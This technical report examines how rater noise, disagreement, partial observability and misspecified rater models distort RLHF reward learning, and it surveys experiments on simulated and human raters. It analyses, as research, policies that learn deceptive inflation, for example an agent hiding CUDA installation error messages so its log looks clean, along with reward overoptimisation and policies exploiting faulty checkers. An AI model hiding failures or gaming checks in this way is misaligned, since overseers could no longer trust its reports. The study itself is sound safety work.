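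Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its raters come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Pooled learning therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very harmful to the few who need it. A rater's contribution to the Borda count depends only on where an answer ranks among the alternatives, not on how much the answer matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this can also be a safeguard, since giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

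Pooled learning can rank the wrong answer first even when the majority and the average favour the same one. Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A, all without error. A majority prefers A to each of the others, and A is also best on average if its supporters feel strongly enough. But A wins only 51% of its comparisons. Since everyone prefers B to C, B wins about 75% of its comparisons, and the learned reward puts B first.

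That result depended on including C, so the ranking also depends on which answers the developer includes. Procaccia and colleagues construct an example with three groups of people and three answers, then add an exact duplicate of C. The table gives each answer's average share of votes, counting its comparison with itself as a share of one half.

| Answer | Average reward | Win rate with A, B, C | Win rate with A, B, C and a copy of C |
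|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.53 | 53% | 51% |
| B | 2.30 | 50% | 54% |
| C | 2.07 | 47% | 48% |

B beats C 64% of the time and A loses to C slightly more often than not, so the duplicate helps B and hurts A. B now has a higher learned reward than A, although no rater's preferences have changed. This matters in practice because language models often produce several near-copies of the same answer.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to vote dishonestly. A rater who likes A best and B second can help A by choosing much worse answers over B.

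Disagreement can also produce circular majorities, as with the three equal groups of raters described earlier, and no reward can reproduce those. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out that the conflict a reward model faces depends on how finely it represents responses. If the model represents two answers identically, it gives them the same score, which removes both the conflict between them and any real difference in quality. They divide the avoidable loss into the information lost and the conflict that remains. A finer representation reduces the first part and can increase the second. In their experiments on preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total loss. Extra detail can raise the total only when data are limited or the scoring function is restricted,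 because otherwise the reward model could ignore it.

### Remedies and the information they need

The 70/30 problem looks easy to solve if the developer records which group each rater belongs to. The developer can fit each group separately, which gives gaps of 1 and −5, then weight the gaps by group size to get the average of −0.8. Because only about one minority vote in 150 goes to A, estimating the minority's gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes roughly 600 votes from that group.

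Averaging also requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which is a harder problem. From votes, we can infer only the product of a rater's reward gap and their reliability, as we saw when the noise level was unknown. The minority's near-unanimity could mean that they care five times as much as the majority, or that they care equally and choose five times as reliably. In the second case their gap is only 1, and A is better on average by 0.4. We can't tell these cases apart even if we know who cast each vote, so "better on average" depends on an assumption about people that we can't test with comparisons alone.

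The developer can sometimes do without group labels. Earlier work shows that mixed groups can be separated using their pooled votes if there are enough different alternatives, and Procaccia and colleagues note that their impossibility result doesn't contradict this. The developer can also ask raters for numerical scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on such scores converges to the average, but raters then have to use the scale in the same way, and avoiding that difficulty was one reason for collecting comparisons.

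Their method, distributional preference learning, needs no information about who voted or why. The reward model returns a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects the votes. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The test prompts included jailbreaks, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

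| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness votes only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness votes only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all votes | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, all votes, scored by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, all votes, scored by the worst 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range roughly halved the standard model's failures but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. The method also detected the mixture of two kinds of votes. Differences between answers explained 41% of the variation in reward when the votes were pooled, compared with 63% and 53% when the two kinds were kept separate.

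These figures describe reward models, and the experiment did not train a chatbot on them. The cautious score also favours answers that no group strongly dislikes, which is a different target from the average reward. The impossibility result still applies to this method. When A gets 51% of the votes, raters may be nearly indifferent or deeply split. Distributional learning chooses between these explanations partly by assuming a shape for the range of rewards and treating the rewards of the two answers as independent.

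To handle duplicated answers, Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. They prove that near-copies then have little effect on the learned reward. This method requires a measure of how similar two answers are, but no additional information about the raters.

### Raters who see only part of the behaviour

Someone judging a software agent's work may see only a short log of the thousands of operations it performed. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such a rater as having a belief, meaning a probability for each thing the agent might have done given what the rater saw. The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model but compares the returns they expect under this belief. Standard RLHF does not model the belief, so if a given state always produces the same observation, the fitted reward converges to one that scores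 a run by how good it looks to the rater.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics chip. Once the drivers are installed, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try with error messages switched off. A failed installation lowers the reward by 5, and hiding the failure lowers it by 1 more. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, so the rater has to guess which happened.

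| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value if the rater thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely | Apparent value at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | Nothing more | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |
| CUDA failed, with an error message | The error | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| CUDA failed, with the message hidden | Nothing more | −6 | −3 | −5.4 |

A successful installation looks the same whether error messages are on or off. A rater whose suspicion is 50% rates a hidden failure above a visible one, so training favours switching the messages off. If half of all attempts fail, this rater overrates the agent by 1.5 on average. Training stops favouring hidden errors only when the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

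A more suspicious rater creates the opposite problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. A rater with 90% suspicion values stopping at −5.4, which is worse than a failure with a visible error. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the rater will see from the log that it hid nothing.

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with the best policy. The policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better and raters overestimate it more. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less but its true return is lower. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

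They prove that at least one of these faults must occur whenever RLHF on such ratings produces a policy that is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policies don't look best to the rater. A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The RLHF policy looks better than a truly optimal policy but is actually worse, so this difference is larger for the RLHF policy, which means that its overestimate is higher, its underestimate is lower, or both. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it fits the same ratings.

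A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would judge its average return correctly, with little need for the log.

### When modelling the belief restores the reward

If the developer knows the rater's belief, they can account for it by searching for rewards whose expected value under that belief explains the votes. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers the return of every possible run, up to a constant, provided that any change to the step rewards that alters some run's return also changes the rater's expected return for at least one log.

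The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were on, so the votes determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Raising one value and lowering the other to keep that average the same would not change any vote. So a reward that fits all the ratings perfectly could put a very high value on success with the messages off, and a policy trained on it would still hide errors.

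In their second example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The log shows no output for NumPy if it installs successfully, so the rater can't tell success from stopping early. The only scoring change that would leave every vote the same is a bonus for a whole run that no sum of step rewards could produce, so knowing the rater's belief about what happened is enough to recover the true reward.

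Lang and colleagues tested both methods with a simulated rater in four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. The method that accounts for the rater's belief found it in three, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck because the ratings left the reward ambiguous.

Nobody knows a real person's beliefs exactly. When the condition holds, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes at most a proportional error in the recovered return, although the multiplier can be large. If the condition fails, some rewards that fit the ratings can lead to worse policies than ignoring the belief altogether. People also don't form beliefs about every operation a computer carried out, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the features that matter to them. A developer could also have some runs fully inspected,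 or let raters question the policy about what it did, though the answers would have to be trustworthy.

### Assuming the wrong rule for how people choose

A rater who sees all of the behaviour may still choose by a different rule from the one the model assumes. Some people judge decisions by regret, as in the delivery-van study by Knox and colleagues, and others look only a few steps ahead. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, in simulations with demonstrations, a learner that knows about such habits sometimes finds the reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. Treating every person as noisily rational harmed inference much more than the habits themselves did. In one grid example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes the person looks far ahead infers that the distant reward can't be much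 larger.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how accurate the model of the rater has to be. In the worst case, an adversary can construct a small bias in behaviour that causes an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions that they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the rater. They checked the theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

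The Bradley-Terry formula shows how both can be true. A vote share of 99% implies a reward gap of 4.6 and a share of 99.99% implies 9.2, so an error of one percentage point in the share can double the inferred gap. As the share approaches 100%, the possible error in the gap grows without limit. If every share lies between 10% and 90%, the same one-point error changes the gap by at most about 0.11. This is another effect of the loss's curvature, because nearly unanimous votes provide little information about the size of a gap. A large error in the gap doesn't always change the policy much. With β = 1 and an evenly split starting policy, the optimal policy gives the better answer 99% of the time if the gap is 4.6 and 99.99% if it is 9.2.

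Developers can therefore benefit from improving an imperfect model of raters, provided the comparisons include plenty of close calls.

### A claim about the number of comparisons

Misspecification might also slow learning. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, claims that ranking n responses takes on the order of n log n comparisons if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, and on the order of n² if it is wrong to any degree. For 500 responses, ignoring constants, the number of comparisons rises from about 3,100 to 250,000.

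The claim rests on a plausible idea. Under the Bradley-Terry model, votes on A against C and on B against C also help to rank A against B. If choices on any pair can depart from the model, this indirect evidence becomes unreliable and raters may have to compare every pair directly, which for 500 responses means almost 125,000 pairs.

The theorem covers only the case where the developer draws pairs uniformly at random, wants the complete ranking, and faces the worst departure from the model of a given size γ. Here γ is the largest error in any vote share under the best-fitting reward. Guo acknowledges that choosing pairs more cleverly can restore the n log n rate. The "any degree" claim holds only as n grows without limit. For a fixed number of responses, the change in the thesis occurs at a threshold proportional to the smallest reward gap divided by n, so a small enough departure does no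 harm.

The printed proof is also hard to reconcile with the result. The full bound is n²/γ², so a larger departure from the model would require fewer comparisons. Substituting the proof sketch's limit on the information in each vote gives a bound proportional to n²γ² divided by the square of the smallest gap. This bound grows with γ, as one would expect. Guo's simulations do support quadratic growth in comparisons with the number of responses, at four sizes from 50 to 500. At γ = 0.01, 500 responses took about 25 times as many comparisons as 100 did.

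The theorem comes from a doctoral thesis submitted to the University of Hong Kong in May 2026, and no peer-reviewed version is known. For now, the jump to n² is better treated as a conjecture about worst cases than as an established property of RLHF.

Guo also argues that real preference data are well past the threshold, citing studies of how often annotators disagree. But disagreement doesn't measure departure from the Bradley-Terry model, because the model can fit a vote of 88 to 12 exactly. Showing departure requires vote shares that no single reward can reproduce, such as circular majorities.

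Even a correct version of the theorem would have little bearing on most reward models, which predict scores from shared features and don't learn a separate score for each response. For a linear reward, standard theory implies that the estimate still approaches the best-fitting reward at the usual rate.

The thesis also claims that a separate reward model is less affected by misspecification than direct preference optimisation is, which would matter to developers. Its proof assumes that the network can represent some reward very close to the true one, but that doesn't mean training will find it. Both methods minimise the same loss on the same votes, so with enough flexibility and data they approach the same best-fitting reward.

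## Experiments with simulated raters and a known reward

Researchers cannot observe a human rater's true reward, so they test the theory by replacing the rater with a program. The experimenter chooses a reward, the program uses it to answer comparisons, and the experimenter reverses or distorts some of the answers before the learner sees them. The experimenter then scores the fitted reward or the trained policy using the original reward.

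The true reward for a simulated robot is usually a formula that comes with the task. Good writing has no such formula, so experimenters working with language models often take a large reward model already trained on human comparisons, called the gold reward model, and treat its scores as the true reward. Any mismatch between those scores and what people want can't appear as an error in the results, because the experiment defines the scores as correct.

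An experimenter can change one kind of error and hold everything else fixed, so these experiments are good evidence of how much harm a given error does, but not of how often people make it. For example, reversing a random 10% of a simulated rater's answers shows the effect of random mistakes at that rate, though real raters may not err that way.

### Overoptimisation without any wrong labels

A policy can overoptimise even if every label is correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an experiment whose design later work followed. The gold reward model, from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of a policy's answers and always preferred the answer it scored higher. The experimenters held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest.

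Error-free labels give only a ranking, so the experimenters rescaled each fitted model's scores to match the gold model's choice probabilities on a separate set of pairs. A developer with human raters would need many votes on each pair to do the same. The experimenters also tried drawing labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities and got noisier results.

The true and fitted rewards can diverge in such an experiment. Suppose 89.9% of the starting policy's answers are ordinary, with a true and fitted reward of 0, and 10% are good, with a true and fitted reward of 1. The remaining 0.1% have a true reward of −2 but a fitted reward of 3.

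| KL penalty β | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| 0.3 | 2.68 | −1.60 |

At first, training mainly makes the good answers more common, and both averages rise. Then the overrated answers increasingly replace them. If further comparisons lowered the overrated answers' fitted reward from 3 to 1.5, the true reward could rise to about 0.69, at β = 0.25, before falling to −0.79 at β = 0.1. In this example, more data delays overoptimisation and raises the peak, but the true reward still falls because the reward model still overrates the worst answers.

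The early scaling laws related performance to how hard the policy was optimised, measured by its KL divergence from the starting policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of preference data to the formula. The gold reward model has 70 billion parameters and the fitted ones have 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it holds for best-of-N sampling and for policies reweighted by the exponential of their reward. It also holds when the labels are noisy, so a developer facing ordinary noise could in principle estimate how much optimisation a given dataset supports.

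### Five kinds of imperfect rater

The best-known set of simulated rater errors comes from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a robot-control benchmark in which a program compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour. Lee, Smith and colleagues started with a simulated rater that always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, then changed one thing about it at a time.

| Simulated rater | How the program answers |
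|---|---|
| Noisy choice | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs mostly when the totals are close |
| Mistakes | Reverses 10% of the correct answers at random |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little |
| Ties | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

The experiments used two walking tasks, one with a two-legged figure and one with a four-legged figure, and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. For walking, the score was the policy's true return divided by the return of a policy trained directly on the true reward. For the arm, the score was based on how often the policy completed the task. Each result summarises ten runs.

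Raters who gave wrong answers did the most harm. Both learning algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested were fairly efficient with correct labels but often did poorly when raters chose noisily or made mistakes. Raters who skipped questions or declared ties did little harm, and on the harder tasks, such as walking on four legs, they even led to better results than a rater who answered every question correctly.

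When two clips are almost equally good, an error-free rater who can't declare a tie still picks the better one every time, and the fit treats this as evidence of a definite gap in reward. A tie is evidence that the gap is close to zero, which would explain the result for ties.

It is less obvious why the noisy rater does so much damage, since its choices follow the same model that the learner fits. The estimate is therefore consistent (leaving aside the limits of the network), but these learners had a fixed number of comparisons. The rater that makes mistakes causes a further problem because it is otherwise perfect, so the better clip wins 90% of the time whether it is slightly or vastly better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2, so every pair appears to have that same gap.

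Only the short-sighted rater favours a recognisable kind of clip, one that ends well. It gives a step ten steps before the end about a third as much weight as the last step. Lee and colleagues do not single this rater out when they discuss their results. The walking tasks are probably a mild test of this error, because the end of a walking clip looks much like its beginning. A task in which the robot does damage early on to get a good finish would be a harsher test.

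Lee and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true reward when the labels had no errors. In the sweeping and two-legged walking tasks, the two rewards rose and fell together reasonably well over a run. Their scales differed because the network could only produce scores within a fixed range. Label smoothing did not help with wrong labels, which agrees with the earlier calculation that smoothing shrinks the gaps a second time.

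### Why accuracy can survive when the gaps do not

Another approach is to take a real dataset, flip some of its labels and see what the reward model loses. The true reward is then unknown, but the experimenter knows which errors were added. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this with four public datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. (This is a different Shen from the one whose team tested the consistency of reward models.)

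With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy changed little until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are extremely robust to noise.

The percentages make the reward models look more robust than they are, because random guessing gets half the comparisons right. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, random guessing achieves 71% of that. If the model keeps 95% of its best accuracy, it still gets 66.5% of comparisons right, but if it keeps 78.9%, it gets only 55% right and has lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

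Accuracy also does not show whether the reward gaps have shrunk, because it counts only whether the better answer comes first. With 30% of votes reversed, a true gap of 2 shrinks to 0.63 by the formula for flipped votes. The model still ranks the pair correctly, but training with a KL penalty will favour the better answer much less.

Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage in the predicted probabilities. As they flipped more labels, the probability that a reward model gave to the better answer moved towards 0.5, for every model and dataset. It moved fastest for HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, and for a set of Chatbot Arena votes. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have contained more errors to begin with, in which case added flips do more damage. If a fifth of the original labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of all the labels at random makes 38% wrong.

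The shrinkage can improve calibration. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from how often it is right. On the UltraFeedback dataset, it fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The reward model had been overconfident, and the flips happened to correct some of that. We therefore can't assume that a reward model trained on the original labels has reward gaps of the right size.

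In these experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out data from the same source by a few percentage points at best. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, larger datasets often brought no improvement and sometimes made the reward model worse. In one comparison, training on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset worked better than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, which is another example of the coverage problem.

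### Randomised labels are milder than flipped ones

Some datasets record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. In HelpSteer2, labels run from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to 3 (much better), with 0 for a tie. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fits a reward model to such labels by learning thresholds along with the reward. A reward gap above the highest threshold predicts a 3, a gap between the two highest thresholds predicts a 2, and so on.

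To test this method, they replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. This does less damage than flipping the same share, because three of the seven levels favour the right answer, three favour the wrong one, and one is a tie. The second column of the table gives the equivalent share of flipped labels, ignoring ties. The last two columns give accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar benchmark. Guessing would score 0.5 on either.

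| Labels randomised | Equivalent flips | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 23% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 36% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

A score of 0.722 with three quarters of the labels randomised is less remarkable than it sounds, because this corresponds to flipping about 36% of them, and in theory the better answer should still come out ahead at that rate. The conversion is simpler with two-way choices, where replacing a share of the votes with coin tosses flips half that share.

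Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, meant to represent raters who misjudge the scale. It had hardly any effect. Even when they shifted every label, RewardBench accuracy was 0.846, slightly above the score with clean labels, and the lowest score at any level of shift was 0.808. They think this is because the learned thresholds absorb the raters' bias.

This result does not show that reward models tolerate systematic errors as this report defines them. The program moved each label one level up or down with equal probability, so it favoured neither answer. It also never reversed a preference. At worst, it turned a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference. Nearly all the labels kept the order of the answers, which explains the result better than the thresholds do.

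Thresholds could correct a different error, in which raters exaggerate every preference by one level. A shift that always favours the more flattering answer would remain, because the same thresholds apply to every pair and the correction would have to depend on which answer flatters the user. Slight preferences for a correct answer over a more flattering one would become ties, ties would become preferences for the flattering answer, and the learned reward would include a bonus for flattery.

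Small differences between these scores mean little, because a model trained entirely on random labels got 67% of the reasoning pairs and 44% of the harder chat pairs right, even though it could learn nothing useful from those labels.

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the size of reward models' mistakes, which accuracy does not capture. On RewardBench, a standard Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, scoring the worse answer higher by an average of 3.8. Their model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, by an average of 0.5. The lower number of mistakes is solid evidence for using the strength of preferences. Their smaller size is harder to interpret because the two methods set the scale of the reward differently, and a model with smaller scores overall also makes smaller mistakes.

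### Effects on the trained policy

Tests of reward models don't show how much rater error harms the policy trained with them. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained policies on noisy labels and scored those policies with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each policy was a 770-million-parameter language model that learned either to summarise Reddit posts or to be a helpful assistant. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, which the experimenters grouped into four pairs for the simulated raters to compare.

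The experiments used direct preference optimisation to train policies on labels with three kinds of noise. The first flipped labels at random. The second came from a simulated Bradley-Terry rater whose choices were made more or less erratic. The third added a random bonus or penalty to each answer's score before the comparison, to imitate an inaccurate reward model. Each kind was adjusted to make between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. The experiments then measured how often the gold reward model scored the trained policy's answer higher than the starting policy's.

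When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still won more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong, but it did worse than the starting policy with 50% wrong.

The theory of random flips predicts this acceleration, because matching the results of clean labels takes about 6 times as many labels at 30% noise and 100 times as many at 45%. A large dataset can compensate for the early increases in noise but not the later ones. At 50%, training moves the policy in an arbitrary direction.

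The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same error rate, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on the rate and not the type. That conclusion is safe only for errors that, like these, don't favour a recognisable kind of answer. Even the third kind gives its bonuses regardless of an answer's content. The win rate also counts tiny and huge improvements equally, so it could miss differences in how much each kind of noise reduces the true reward.

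A heavier KL penalty did not help against noise and sometimes made the policy worse. We should expect this because random flips already weaken optimisation, and a heavier penalty weakens it further. The penalty is more useful against overrated answers, but these policies had less opportunity to find any because they learned from comparisons of their own starting answers.

Discarding doubtful comparisons helped in some cases. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs in which the gold reward model gave the better answer at least an 80% chance of winning. This removed more than half of the data, but the policies still improved under the second and third kinds of noise, which produce most of their errors in close pairs. Filtering did not help with random flips, because these are as common in clear cases as in close ones. Stricter filtering removed too much data and made the policy worse. The benefit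 would probably be smaller in practice, because a developer would have to judge which pairs are close without the gold reward.

### Errors concentrated in certain comparisons

A rater's errors can depend on the clips being compared without always favouring the same kind of behaviour. For example, a rater may be careless when two clips look alike and pick the wrong one, whichever is better. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared such errors with random label flips. They used simulated robots with known rewards and reversed the same share of labels in each condition.

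The table gives the average true return over five runs with 30% of labels reversed. Higher is better, but only within a column.

| Labels the program reversed | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Mostly pairs that differ in the force at the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward model scored most alike | 498 | 182 | 195 |
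| Pairs that were both similar and scored alike | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Random flips did the most damage to Walker and the least to the other two robots. Returns often varied by more than 100 points between runs, so only the larger differences deserve much weight. At 10% noise, the content-dependent errors led to lower returns than random flips in 20 of 24 cases, but in only four of the eight Walker cases.

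Reversing the labels on the pairs that the reward model scores most alike is especially harmful for HalfCheetah. The overall error rate is 30%, but every label in this group is wrong. The theory guarantees the correct order of the answers only if fewer than half the votes on a pair are reversed, and these pairs don't meet that condition. This rater is somewhat artificial, because a person doesn't know which pairs the reward model scores alike.

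Errors between similar clips can be nearly harmless, since such clips usually have similar rewards. Li and colleagues tested language models that can read images as raters. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model got 45.8% of its comparisons wrong. The policy trained on those comparisons still reached a return of −201, where values closer to zero are better. With random flips at the same rate, the return was −2,237. The model made most of its mistakes on nearly identical images, so the learned reward still penalised a falling pole. In a harder task, where a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal, the policies failed with either kind of error.

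RIME, the main learning method in these tests, is meant to correct label errors by keeping labels that agree with the reward model's current predictions and flipping those that strongly disagree. Methods without such a filter often did as well or better. RIME did not come first in 94% of the HalfCheetah cases, 63% of the Walker cases and 56% of the Quadruped cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes learning an accurate reward from labels whose errors depend on the example as an open problem.

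Filters of this kind also look promising on human labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF comparisons, changing only the order of the data. The average of the ten models disagreed with the human label on about a quarter of the pairs. A reward model trained only on the pairs with the strongest disagreement did worse than chance on held-out comparisons, and flipping those labels made them useful for training.

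Wang and colleagues argue that standard methods for noisy labels are poorly suited to preference data because they assume that errors don't depend on the example. Their results fit this view but would look much the same if people's errors were random. Ten models trained on the whole dataset would still tend to disagree with labels reversed by chance, and a model trained on those labels alone would learn reversed preferences.

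Filtering could make a shared bias worse. In the earlier example, 60% of raters choose a flattering falsehood and 40% choose the correct answer. All ten reward models would learn to score the falsehood higher, and the filter would mark votes for the correct answer as errors.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

Of the experiments with injected noise described here, only B-Pref, with its short-sighted rater, gives raters a lasting preference for one kind of answer. The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that random errors mostly cancel than that systematic errors do not. The closest evidence on systematic errors comes from automatic checkers, which are programs or language models that decide whether an answer is correct. These are not preference raters, but a policy trained on their verdicts also learns from their mistakes.

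*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, separates systematic errors that a policy can learn to exploit for reward from those it cannot, which behave much like noise. In one experiment, faulty tests for programming problems accepted some wrong solutions. This raised the reward during training, but over 800 steps the policy did not learn to produce more of the wrong solutions that passed, and its accuracy on new problems stayed the same. In another, experimenters replaced correct reference answers to mathematics problems with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

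Policies can also adapt to a checker that wrongly rejects good answers. One checker rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. Error rates alone are a poor guide to how a policy will respond. In work the review cites, language-model judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. The policies of Gao and colleagues still improved when 45% of their labels were wrong. The tasks and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the difference is that a judge repeats the same mistake on the same kind of answer, so the policy can adapt to it.

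## How human raters err

With human raters, unlike simulated ones, researchers rarely have correct answers to compare the labels against, so they estimate error from the labels themselves. They check how often two raters agree, how often one rater gives the same judgement when asked again, and how often the labels differ from the predictions of a model trained on them. None of these checks can detect a mistake that all the raters share.

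### Agreement between raters

About 40 contractors rated answers for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

The figures were similar in an earlier project on summarising Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement between raters in the training data and 73% in the main evaluation. The project's researchers also agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

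Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently misses it with probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

With e = 0.16, agreement is 73%. A disagreement rate of 27% therefore requires only 16% of the labels to be wrong.

Differences in taste can produce 73% agreement between raters even if nobody makes an error. If 84% of people sincerely prefer one answer in each pair and 16% prefer the other, two people chosen at random agree 73% of the time. They also agree that often if everyone makes the same choice on 46% of the pairs and opinion divides evenly on the rest.

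Shared errors don't lower agreement at all. Suppose the raters' common view is wrong on 30% of the pairs, perhaps because the better-sounding answer contains a mistake they can't spot. If each rater still disagrees with the common view 16% of the time, agreement stays at 73%, but 36% of the labels are wrong by the standard of informed judgement.

In the summarisation project, taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone, including the researchers, independently departed from a common view 17% of the time, we would expect a rise to 78%. If all the disagreement came from pairs of summaries on which raters were evenly split, the majority choice would agree with the researchers no more often than a single rater did. Most pairs therefore seem to have had an answer that most raters would favour, though that preference could reflect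 taste or a shared mistake as well as accuracy.

The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that many disagreements came from details one person had missed, although people may also have deferred to each other. Leaving out raters with low agreement did not improve the reward model, as we should expect if their errors were mostly random.

An apparent rater error can also be a sound judgment. When the project moved on to news articles, raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary. The researchers examined 20 cases where this preference was strong and found that 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

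Recent figures for agreement on scores are no higher. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) re-analysed scores from 15 raters in the same project. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for factual accuracy. Pairs of raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but most raters gave the top score so often that they would frequently have matched by chance.

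### The estimate that 39% of labels are noisy

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with the confident predictions of a classifier trained on the same dataset. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 examples.

HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs of answers, so the number of examples suggests that the classifier judged each answer separately. It would then have had to predict whether an answer won its comparison without seeing the competing answer. No classifier could do this reliably, even if raters never made mistakes, because a good answer can lose to a better one.

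For example, suppose the quality of each answer is drawn independently from the same distribution. An answer better than 60% of all answers then wins 60% of its comparisons, so the best prediction is that it won, which is wrong 40% of the time. Averaged over all answers, the best possible classifier contradicts 25% of perfectly accurate labels. If the two answers in each pair are similar in quality, it contradicts more of them. Cleanlab doesn't flag every contradiction, so this 25% isn't directly comparable with the 39%, but it shows that a high flag rate is weak evidence of rater error.

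The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% to 6.1% of examples in three datasets that score answers individually, and 48% in SHP, which pairs Reddit comments. A low rate doesn't prove that labels are accurate either. The rate for UltraFeedback was only 6.1%, but its scores come from a language model, so the low rate mainly shows that the scores are predictable.

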